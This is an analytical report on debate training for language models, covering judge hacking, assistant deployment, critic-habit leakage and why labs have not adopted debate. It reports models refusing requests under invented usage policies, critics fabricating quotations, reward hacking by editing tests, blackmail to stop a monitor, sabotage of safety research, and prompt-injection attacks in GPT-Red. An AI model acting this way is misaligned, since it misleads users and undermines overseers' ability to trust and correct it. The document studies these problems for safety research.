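| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
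|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The experiment was a severe test because the answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and there was no opponent to point out errors. The acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, so low accuracy allowed a large gap. When the model reasoned normally and solved most of the problems, the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

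Zhou addressed this by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem, and Kenton and colleagues' judge failed on about a third of its problems. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject correct solutions it could not find itself, so the method helps least when the proposer has become better than the judge.

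A much stronger judge can also be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, to teach smaller judges and to evaluate the models that those judges trained. Some of these models scored very well by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model, beat the baseline in about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The smaller judges may have inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses by learning from its reasoning, but they had not learned from GPT-4.1. Scoring criteria did not solve the problem for judges that gave scores without reasoning first. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found that explicit criteria made every judge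 it tested harder to fool, but those judges did not face a policy that was learning to exploit them.

A small set of questions with known answers, hidden from the players and the judge, is a more reliable check. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is 4.3 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a small decline. Detecting a two-point difference between two checkpoints at two standard errors would take about 3,750 questions for each, or fewer if both answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.

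The set is also useful before training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al.) recommends checking whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Known answers can also improve the rewards themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gave the evaluator the correct answer for some of the training prompts. Doing this for 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the reward hacking. However, questions whose answers influence the rewards no longer provide an independent check, so the developer needs a separate set for evaluation.

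This assumes that the questions with known answers resemble the real task. A proposer could stay accurate on competition mathematics while learning to oversell research plans. For tasks like writing research plans, experts would have to grade a sample of the proposer's work without seeing the judge's verdicts.

### Debate results and release benchmarks

Developers usually base release decisions partly on benchmarks that score a single model's answers. These benchmarks can also be used with self-play, as in *SPIRAL*, where Liu and colleagues tested their models on eight reasoning benchmarks not used in training. Running such benchmarks on each saved proposer takes little compute compared with a cross-play grid. It also reveals losses in skills that the debates do not exercise and so cannot measure.

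Benchmarks can also miss what debate training teaches. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) observes that they score an answer without testing how the model responds when someone disputes it. In experiments on two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, further training for correct answers did little for this ability, while training against the model's own objections changed it. A debate-trained model might therefore get better at defending correct answers without scoring higher on benchmarks. A developer could test this by disputing both correct and incorrect answers and counting how often the model keeps the correct ones and corrects the others. The second count is necessary because a model that has learned to win arguments may defend its mistakes just as firmly.

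## Turning a debate-trained model into an assistant

A debate-trained model can do well on all these measures and still be awkward to use, because it has practised a narrow task. In the Gemini experiment, the proposer's prompt always contained instructions to convince a judge and not to write code, a warning that an opponent would look for any error, and an assurance that every question was solvable. People who use an assistant ask vague questions, change their minds, upload files and expect the model to run programs.

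Text written for a judge can suit a user poorly, as one answer from Kenton and colleagues' single-player baseline shows. The problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch. The model wrongly assumed that letter 9 would always be the next one typed, and reached 128 instead of 704. It then imagined the critic and the judge approving each step, called the problem an "easy win" and repeated the words "to be rewarded". The proposer in the debate runs did not develop this habit, but it still took shortcuts. It also occasionally declared a problem flawed, which in an assistant would look like refusing a reasonable request.

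Part of this gap would exist without debate. RLVR on the same problems also teaches a model to produce one answer in a fixed format, and developers train that model on other kinds of task as well. Debate complicates this further because the model writes for a judge and may spend half its training attacking its opponent's answers.

### Serving only the first turn

The simplest solution is to serve only the proposer's opening answer, as Kenton and colleagues plan to do. Wells and colleagues also expect a deployed model to produce a proposal with no debate after it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already extended the idea to systems that act in the world. Such a system would need one debate per action during training but could then act without debate.

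Serving only the first turn means the critic and the judge never run, so debate training could increase the compute per answer only by making answers longer.

A debate-trained model's opening turn can serve as an assistant's reply only if it contains the model's own answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, one debater had to defend the correct answer to a question about a story, and the other had to defend the most tempting wrong one. For one question, the choice was whether a family was travelling together as missionaries hoping to colonise new planets or to make money. Training made the model better at arguing for whichever answer it received, but gave it no practice at choosing between them. To get an answer from such a model, a developer would have to generate a case for each side of every question and ask a judge to pick.

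Irving and colleagues gave a safety reason for letting players choose their own positions. If nobody has to defend a false answer, the game does not explicitly train anyone to deceive. The proposer in the newer games has this freedom, but the critic has much less. The critic's reward is 1 − *r* whether the solution is right or wrong, so against a correct solution it can win votes only if the judge makes a mistake. Once the proposer gets about 75% of problems right, about three-quarters of the critic's training examples involve correct solutions. If half of each batch trains the critic, these examples are over a third of all the training data.

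Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may make false claims, and compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues a client's case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Discarding the critic's output keeps its false claims away from users. But when the two roles share weights, users still talk to the network that learned to make those claims.

### Whether the critic's habits spread

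Critics trained against the weakened judge in the Gemini experiment invented quotations and bluffed about the mathematics. Research on reward hacking gives some reason to worry that such habits could appear elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The prompt described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. After only 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were doing so almost every time.

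Jose and Stastny then put the models in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, an assistant at a trading firm could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it. Models that had learned to cheat scored worse across these and other tests than models that had not. When a narrow bad habit spreads into general bad behaviour, researchers call it emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny were following up a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research.

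According to Kenton and colleagues, the main purpose of debate training is to keep a model from learning that the ends justify the means. They give the example of a coding agent that discovers it can edit the tests it has to pass. The agent may learn this lesson if training rewards the trick often enough, and a critic could prevent that by exposing the trick to the judge. However, a critic that wins by inventing quotations is also exploiting a flaw in its reward. If the proposer and critic share weights, the model could learn as critic the same lesson that debate is meant to keep it from learning as proposer.

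The evidence from two-role training is indirect and mixed. In the Gemini run where Kenton and colleagues prompted both players to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training. The proposer's peak accuracy barely fell, so fabrication in one role did not stop the model from solving problems in the other. But a model that answers competition problems correctly could still invent a quotation when a user asks about a contract.

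An OpenAI paper provides weak evidence that two roles trained into one model can interfere with each other. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write correct solutions under a "helpful" prompt and convincing wrong ones under a "sneaky" prompt. The helpful solutions became less accurate towards the end of each round of training. They suggest shared weights as a possible cause, but did not test this by giving the helpful role separate weights.

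No one appears to have published a test of whether a debate critic's habits carry over to ordinary use. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate on sycophancy, persuasion and deception to future work. A test would take few resources compared with the training. It could start with requests that resemble the critic's task, such as reviewing code or checking an essay. A developer could give the model 200 correct functions and 200 with a known bug, ask for a review of each, and count how often it reports a bug that isn't there. Comparing the starting model, the single-player baseline and the debate-trained model would show whether debate had raised the number of false alarms. A text search could catch invented quotations. The test should also include unrelated tasks, because in Jose and Stastny's experiment the bad behaviour spread well beyond programming.

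### Keeping the roles apart

Giving the proposer and critic separate weights is the most direct protection against the effects of the critic's reward, but it uses more memory. The developer releases the proposer, which has never been updated on that reward. The proposer would also lose any benefit from practice at finding errors. Separate weights don't prevent the proposer from picking up bad habits in its own rebuttals.

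A developer may be able to separate the roles without a second full model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a frozen network. The proposer and critic could each have an adapter on the same network, and the developer would release only the proposer's. Small adapters can learn such roles, at least on easy problems. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used the smallest standard adapter size to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems either honestly or deceptively. Kenton and colleagues trained all the weights of a much larger model, so it is unclear whether adapters would be enough for their task.

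Role prompts are easy to add, and their exact wording may matter. Jose and Stastny tested inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. Their prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The models still learned to cheat, but their scores on the other tests were close to those of models that had never cheated. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission is less likely to learn to break rules in general.

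By that logic, the default critic prompt in the Gemini experiment was a poor choice. It called misleading the judge "a direct failure" of the critic's role, but training then rewarded the critic for doing it. A more adversarial prompt produced the same debates, but the two prompts might have different effects on the assistant. A developer worried about leakage could openly describe the critic's turn as an exercise in one-sided argument.

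Whether this would work for debate is still a guess, and the method has weaknesses even where researchers have tried it. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. They also warn that giving a model permission to cheat can make it learn to cheat faster, which in debate could help the critic overpower the proposer. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A debate-trained model might therefore seem honest in ordinary conversation but return to the critic's habits when a user asks it to find faults in something.

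Asking the model about its attitudes would not be enough to predict its behavior. Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare a model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents or an inoculation prompt. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models, on a scale where higher means more misaligned.

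A prompt that keeps the critic's habits out of the assistant might also keep out the proposer's good habits. Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of solutions written for the debate, after a prompt had warned the model of an opponent. The model may be less careful without that warning. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the proposer an ordinary user's request during training, with no mention of a debate. Only the opening prompt would have to change, since the critic and the judge would still receive their own instructions.

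### Keeping the ability to follow instructions

A model trained on one format for long enough can get worse at other tasks. To guard against this, Arnesen and colleagues mixed in ordinary instructions and responses when they first taught their model to debate by imitation. They added one example from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, for every two debate examples. Their main results cover win rates and the judge's accuracy, so they do not show how much the mixture helped.

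Reinforcement learning also risks teaching a model to ignore instructions that conflict with the reward. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong answer, it did so at first, and one early response included a reminder that it was supposed to be wrong. About a fifth of the way through training, it had learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem. This was good for accuracy and encouraging for safety, since the reward overrode a harmful prompt. But the same pressure would apply to harmless requests that lose the model votes. If a user asks for a one-sentence answer and the judge prefers a full derivation, training will favour the derivation. The developer would have to tell the judge to enforce the user's instructions as well as check whether the answer is right.

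An assistant also needs to learn when to admit ignorance. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward a player that says it doesn't know and can defend that claim. In the Gemini experiment, every question had an answer, and a response without one received a negative reward. This suits competition mathematics, but it gives the model no reason to tell a user that a request lacks a necessary detail. Training could include questions with missing information, where the best first turn is to ask the user for it. The critic could then argue that the model should have been able to answer without asking.

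### Clear answers or defensive ones

Writing for a sceptical opponent could make answers easier to follow, or it could fill them with caveats. The best evidence that an adversary can improve clarity comes from prover-verifier games, in which a small verifier model learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became almost unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less reliable.

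The game then alternated between training the verifier and training the prover, the model that writes the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues first subtracted the average verifier score for a group of solutions, leaving a relative score *V*. For a solution that scored above average, the reward was

- *V* for a correct solution or −*V* for an incorrect one, in the helpful role
- −*V* for a correct solution or *V* for an incorrect one, in the sneaky role

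Any other solution got −1. The helpful solutions became more accurate over the rounds, and by the end people could check them as reliably as solutions from the starting model. But their accuracy was lower than training for correctness alone could achieve, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the accuracy at about 60% for the helpful solutions and about 80% for training on correctness alone.

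Debate might not have the same effect on clarity. The helpful prover's reward depended on known answers, which debate does not use. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which is closer to training with an AI judge. People then became no better at judging the solutions from one round to the next, although this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. The verifier's relative size also mattered. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked well, while with one as large as the prover, the prover wrote accurate but hard-to-read solutions. A developer who picks the strongest available judge to resist judge hacking may therefore weaken the incentive to write clearly.

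It may be possible to train a model to write easily checked solutions without making it less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer and another explain it. Kim and Lee tested this by training a solver for correctness, freezing it, and training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator's versions were right on 56.9%. A model trained in the ordinary game, where one model does both jobs, got 22.3%. The translations became shorter and better organised over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not ask people to check them. They also note that the model in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the difference.

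The Gemini proposer already had such room in its private reasoning, so debate may reduce accuracy less than the early prover-verifier games did. Two of its solutions show how adversarial training can affect the writing. In one, the model found two values of *x* that solved a logarithm problem, checked both by substitution, and ruled out the special case *x* = 1. The substitutions would help a student, but the model then explained again why the special case failed, which would not help. In the other, from a run with the weakened judge, the model added an unnecessary passage of calculus, and the critic's only objection was to that passage. Unnecessary text can therefore give the critic something to object to, which discourages padding.

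The model probably still has a small incentive to add caveats, because the opening solution had no word limit. Suppose a caveat prevents an objection on 5% of problems and saves a tenth of the votes each time. It adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the average reward, so training slightly favours putting it in every answer, even though it is useless in 95% of them. A length penalty of more than 0.005 for the extra sentence would reverse that, but too large a penalty would make the model leave out steps that the judge and the user need.

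### One coding request, four routes

Suppose a user reports that an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when a payment times out and the program retries it. A good fix attaches the same key to every attempt at one payment, so the payment company can recognise duplicates. A lazy fix removes the retry, so some payments fail. A dishonest fix changes the test that counts the charges so that it passes.

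If the developer serves only the first turn, the model replies with a patch and a short explanation. During training, a critic would have attacked patches like this one, for instance by pointing out that a patch creates a new key for each attempt and so prevents nothing. If the model has to read files and run tests before it replies, its first turn becomes a long series of actions. Debating each action separately, as Irving and colleagues proposed, would take 40 debates for an attempt with 40 actions. Holding one debate about the finished attempt avoids this, but the critic then has to read a much longer record.

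The user may then ask whether the fix still works if the server restarts between two attempts. The two-turn game doesn't train the model to answer such a challenge, and the longer game trains it to answer the wrong way, because its prompt told the proposer to argue as hard as possible against any criticism. A good assistant would check whether the program saves the key and admit the mistake if it does not. The model has to learn this from other training, such as on conversations where the user's objection is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

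Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs, separates the user from the critic further, because the model the user talks to has never played that role. The developer would collect the proposer's answers to many coding requests, rewrite them in the assistant's usual style, and fine-tune a separate model on them along with ordinary conversations. The payment request would become one example, with the patch and two sentences of explanation. The new model can pick up bad habits from the debate only through these answers.

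Distillation also lets the developer drop answers that lost their debates. If 75% of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the rest, the share of correct answers among those it accepts is

0.75 × 0.8 / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

About 35% of the answers are lost, probably including many of the hardest. The new model may also copy the style of a careful answer without learning the skill behind it. Kim and Lee's translator is the most similar experiment, but it rewrites a solution the solver has already found. A product built that way would have to generate two responses per request, while a distilled model generates only one.

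A third possibility is to make debate one reward among several in a larger training run. Tests can check whether the shop still charges customers twice, while a debate can cover whether the patch is maintainable and does what the user wanted. If *t* is the test score, *r* the proposer's share of the judge's votes, and *w* the weight on the debate, the proposer's reward is

R = (1 − w) × t + w × r

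The votes below are invented, and the advantages are the differences from the mean of the four patches.

| Patch | Test score | Judge's votes | Advantage, w = 0.1 | Advantage, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one key for all attempts | 1 | 0.8 | +0.26 | +0.30 |
| Removes the second attempt | 1 | 0.3 | +0.21 | +0.05 |
| Rewrites the test | 1 | 0.1 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Uses one key but breaks another feature | 0 | 0.6 | −0.66 | −0.30 |

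With a low weight on the debate, training reinforces the dishonest patch even though the critic exposed it and the judge agreed, because the original reward still favours it. With equal weights, the dishonest patch gets a slightly negative advantage. Multiplying the two scores would penalise it more, but a critic that wins every debate could then reduce every reward to zero. In each case, the critic's reward should depend only on the votes, since the critic cannot influence the tests.

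A mixed run also lets the model keep practicing ordinary conversation. If a fifth of the batch comes from debates and half of that trains the critic, the critic's role makes up a tenth of the batch. It is unclear whether such a small share would prevent leakage, because every problem in Jose and Stastny's training set was open to cheating.

The last route is to run the whole debate for the user when the question is hard enough to justify it. For the payment request, the critic might claim that the key disappears when the server restarts and supply a test to show it. The system could run the test, give the result to the proposer, and send the user a corrected patch. If the system debated 5% of requests, all of similar length, the total text generated would rise by about 5% with two-turn debates or 10% with four-turn debates. The judge would require additional compute, and users whose requests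 went to debate would wait longer.

A critic trained only to win is a poor adviser for users because it will allege serious flaws even in correct patches. The system could show users only the objections that a program has confirmed, or it could use a different critic, such as the one Kenton and colleagues trained on known answers to judge solutions correctly.

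## How far infrastructure explains debate's absence from production training

No company appears to have said that it trained a released model by any of these routes, although Irving and colleagues published their proposal in 2018. The state of the training software suggests one explanation:

1. Laboratories built their reinforcement learning pipelines to train one policy.
2. Training two debaters requires costly changes to those pipelines.
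3. The expected gain from debate did not cover that cost.
4. Laboratories therefore left debate out when they trained the models they released.

All four statements could be true without infrastructure having made any difference. Let B be the benefit a developer expects from adding debate to a training run, I the cost of the software and hardware it needs, and O every other cost, such as finding suitable tasks, balancing the players and risking a worse model. The developer leaves debate out if

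B < I + O

but infrastructure decided the matter only if

O < B < I + O

Suppose I is 4 and O is 3. A developer who expects a benefit of 5 leaves debate out, but would adopt it if the infrastructure were free. A developer who expects a benefit of 2 would leave it out either way.

### What the changes cost

Developers built their pipelines for one policy, and in 2025 the mainstream frameworks still mainly supported only one. Anthropic still trained debaters in 2023 with an ordinary PPO trainer. Its debaters never took turns, which avoided a large software problem. But the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* says the format was chosen because the models had lacked the coherence for several rounds, not because of the software.

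Arnesen and colleagues chose DPO for their 2024 debate experiment because it was easier to implement and tune than PPO. DPO learns from stored pairs of speeches, so the program that runs the debates can stay separate from the one that updates the weights. People who train a single model are drawn to DPO for the same reason, so the choice reflects the difficulty of reinforcement learning as much as the difficulty of debate. The team was also just three researchers at a university, and a company that already runs PPO or GRPO every day has much less to gain from avoiding those methods.

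Kenton and colleagues give the fullest list of drawbacks: more training steps, either interference between the roles or twice the memory, and a more complex codebase. Only some of these are infrastructure problems, because better software would not stop two roles from interfering when they share weights or remove the need for extra steps. The paper covers software complexity in one sentence and does not estimate the engineering time.

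At production scale, the extra compute could easily cost more than the code. By the earlier token estimates, a step of two-turn debate costs about 2.4 times as much as a step with the proposer alone, leaving out the judge. Kenton and colleagues do not say how many more steps debate needed. If it needed four times as many, in line with the cut in the learning rate, the whole run would cost

2.4 × 4 ≈ 9.5

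times as much. A small research run would go from about $60 to $600, and few people would abandon a promising method over that. A $1 million run would become a $9.5 million run, and the difference would pay a team of engineers for years.

These prices affect small groups too. The researchers who ran the four-turn mathematics debates have since left Thinking Machines' hosted service to make training cheaper and faster. The cost slowed their work, but they are continuing with debate on different infrastructure.

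### What the teams named as the main obstacle

The next steps that Radhakrishnan proposed in 2023 were more tasks and data, experiments with people, and a test of whether debate still works when the models are scheming against their developers. None of these involved training software. Radhakrishnan called the shortage of tasks and data "the biggest bottleneck to greater performance gains".

Tasks were scarce because the next experiment needed several different ones, each with trustworthy answers and a reason for the judge to need help, and the 2023 run had only one. Anthropic planned to train a debater and a judge together on several tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and train only the debater on a task neither had seen. If the judge's answers on the new task became reliable, debate would have helped it beyond the questions it had trained on.

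This is good evidence about what held back the research, but weaker evidence about why debate is absent from production training. Radhakrishnan was explaining how to get better results and did not discuss why Anthropic had or had not used debate to train Claude.

Three years later, the DeepMind team also put other problems ahead of infrastructure. Kenton and colleagues consider the most critical open question to be whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers. In their post, they describe the critic's bluster as perhaps the most pressing limitation, and they plan to work on less clear-cut tasks and on hacking in the later turns.

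The group behind the four-turn debates had trouble finding data as well. It wanted questions whose answers were easy to score for quality and on which a large open model could still improve. Developers had already trained their models heavily on many of the datasets with easily scored answers, which left little room for improvement. The group asked its readers to suggest datasets. It blamed the critic's spurious attacks on the rules of the game, and expected similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks.

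These accounts may understate how much of an obstacle infrastructure is, because they come from teams that got a training run to work. A team that spent three months on rollout code and gave up would probably have published nothing. The accounts therefore show that infrastructure was not the main obstacle for groups that got past it, but they are weaker evidence of how many groups it stopped.

### How large the expected gain was

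For most of the time since 2018, a developer had little reason to expect a large benefit from debate. Kenton and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that one- and two-turn debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in the first experiments with human debaters. When researchers at New York University later hired experienced competitive debaters, debate did significantly better than a single adviser. Debates between GPT-4 models did not help in the same way. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, recommends debate for hard tasks "once the models are strong enough for this to matter".

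The training results were no more persuasive. They showed no significant gain in the judge's accuracy in 2023 and a small gain on a single reading task in 2024. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues were still setting out which assumptions would have to hold, and what further research was needed, before developers could rely on debate for safety. The Gemini experiment appeared only in August 2026. Kenton and colleagues believe it is the first to show that debate training reduces reward hacking with highly capable models.

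Laboratories also had a simpler method for the tasks that mattered most to them. Kenton and colleagues note that many of the most impressive abilities of current models come from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. In their experiment, RLVR reached higher accuracy than debate on such tasks, without a critic or judge. Debate is meant for tasks that a program cannot check, and nobody has yet shown that it works there. Even with a perfect two-player pipeline, a developer in 2024 could therefore have sensibly chosen RLVR.

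Judges may not have been good enough either. The judges that passed the ability threshold described by Elasky and colleagues were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B, all far more recent than Anthropic's 2023 run. The threshold probably depends on the task, and an older model might pass it on easier questions, though a judge also needs less help with those.

Infrastructure may still have had an indirect effect, by making it expensive to measure the benefit. Radhakrishnan describes reinforcement learning runs as expensive and time-consuming, and tried to reduce the risk by running cheaper tests first. Anthropic would start training only if the model could argue reasonably for both answers, if choosing its most convincing arguments made it win more often, and if the judge did better with the debate than without it. Arcadia Alignment and Elasky and colleagues later ran their studies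 without training any debaters. If training two players had been as easy as training one, some of these groups would probably have done it, and evidence like that from the Gemini experiment might have arrived a year or two earlier.

This indirect effect is the strongest argument that infrastructure explains debate's absence, but it applies less to the largest laboratories. Anthropic had a working debate trainer in 2023 and the money for more runs, but according to one of its own researchers, it lacked tasks.

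### Harder systems that laboratories did build

When the benefit was clear, companies took on engineering at least as difficult as that of a two-turn debate. Moonshot, for example, froze the sub-agents in Kimi K2.5, so it did not have to keep two learners in balance, but it did have to run, schedule and reward far more calls per task than a debate needs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that the next version, Kimi K2.6, raised the limits from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, which are Moonshot's own figures for the finished product.

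OpenAI has gone further and trained opposed models together. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learns to trick AI agents into following malicious instructions, such as those on a web page, while a set of defending models learns to resist. The training used as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI reports that on its hardest benchmark for direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

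This run differs from debate in that the attacker succeeds when a defender misbehaves, which is usually easier to check than which side of an argument is right. But it still needed two kinds of learner, separate rewards and opponents that kept changing, and OpenAI paid for all of it. By 2026, at least one large laboratory could train opposed models at production scale, so a lack of suitable infrastructure can hardly be its main reason for leaving debate out of production training.

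GPT-Red also shows that the two-player software need not be part of the production pipeline. OpenAI finished training the attacker, used it to write attacks, and added those to the training prompts for GPT-5.6. A developer could similarly train a debate proposer in a separate run and distill its best answers into the main one. This would reduce the infrastructure work for any developer that can afford the separate run, because the main pipeline would stay almost unchanged.

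The timing makes it even less likely that infrastructure was decisive. In 2023, when the tools were least suited to debate, the models were also poor debaters. By 2026 the models could argue and judge much better, but developers had also extended the tools to handle many turns and several policies. Infrastructure could have been decisive mainly around 2024 and 2025, and only for a laboratory that already expected a substantial benefit from debate.

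### What companies have disclosed

The claim that laboratories left debate out of production training is partly a guess, because companies publish little about training. Neither Anthropic's 2023 update nor the DeepMind post mentions using debate in a released model. Kenton and colleagues write about how developers might train future systems, which suggests debate was still a research project at DeepMind in August 2026, though it does not rule out a trial elsewhere in the company.

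GPT-Red is the clearest disclosed case of adversarial training in which both sides learned and the results fed into released models. OpenAI had been using earlier versions for about six months when it published its account in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) says this use began with GPT-5.2, while the company's announcement says it began with GPT-5.3. A company can therefore use a method for months before fully describing it in public.

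General documents are less helpful. The training section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 begins by saying that the models learned from "diverse datasets", which would be true with or without debate. Some companies disclose less. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquires training data, which includes basic information such as whether it crawls the web or uses models to generate data. A company that does not disclose this is unlikely to disclose that it trained two models to debate.

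Products that run several agents are not evidence of how those agents were trained. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, for example, describes agents that cooperate to search, analyse and combine findings in real time while answering a request. Codex and Claude Code also run agents in parallel.

How much to infer from silence depends on how likely a company would be to speak. Let *p* be the probability, before looking for any statement, that a given laboratory has used debate in production, and *s* the probability that it would have said so. If it has said nothing, the probability that it has used debate is

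p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose the prior probability *p* that a laboratory has used debate in production training is 20%. Its silence lowers that to about 2% if it would have announced such use nine times in ten, but only to about 18% if it would have done so one time in ten. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published debate research, and their safety teams would have good reason to announce that the method had reached a product, so their silence is stronger evidence against its use than xAI's. But a company might also keep quiet about a method that gave it an advantage, or use debate for a small part of a run and not think it worth mentioning.
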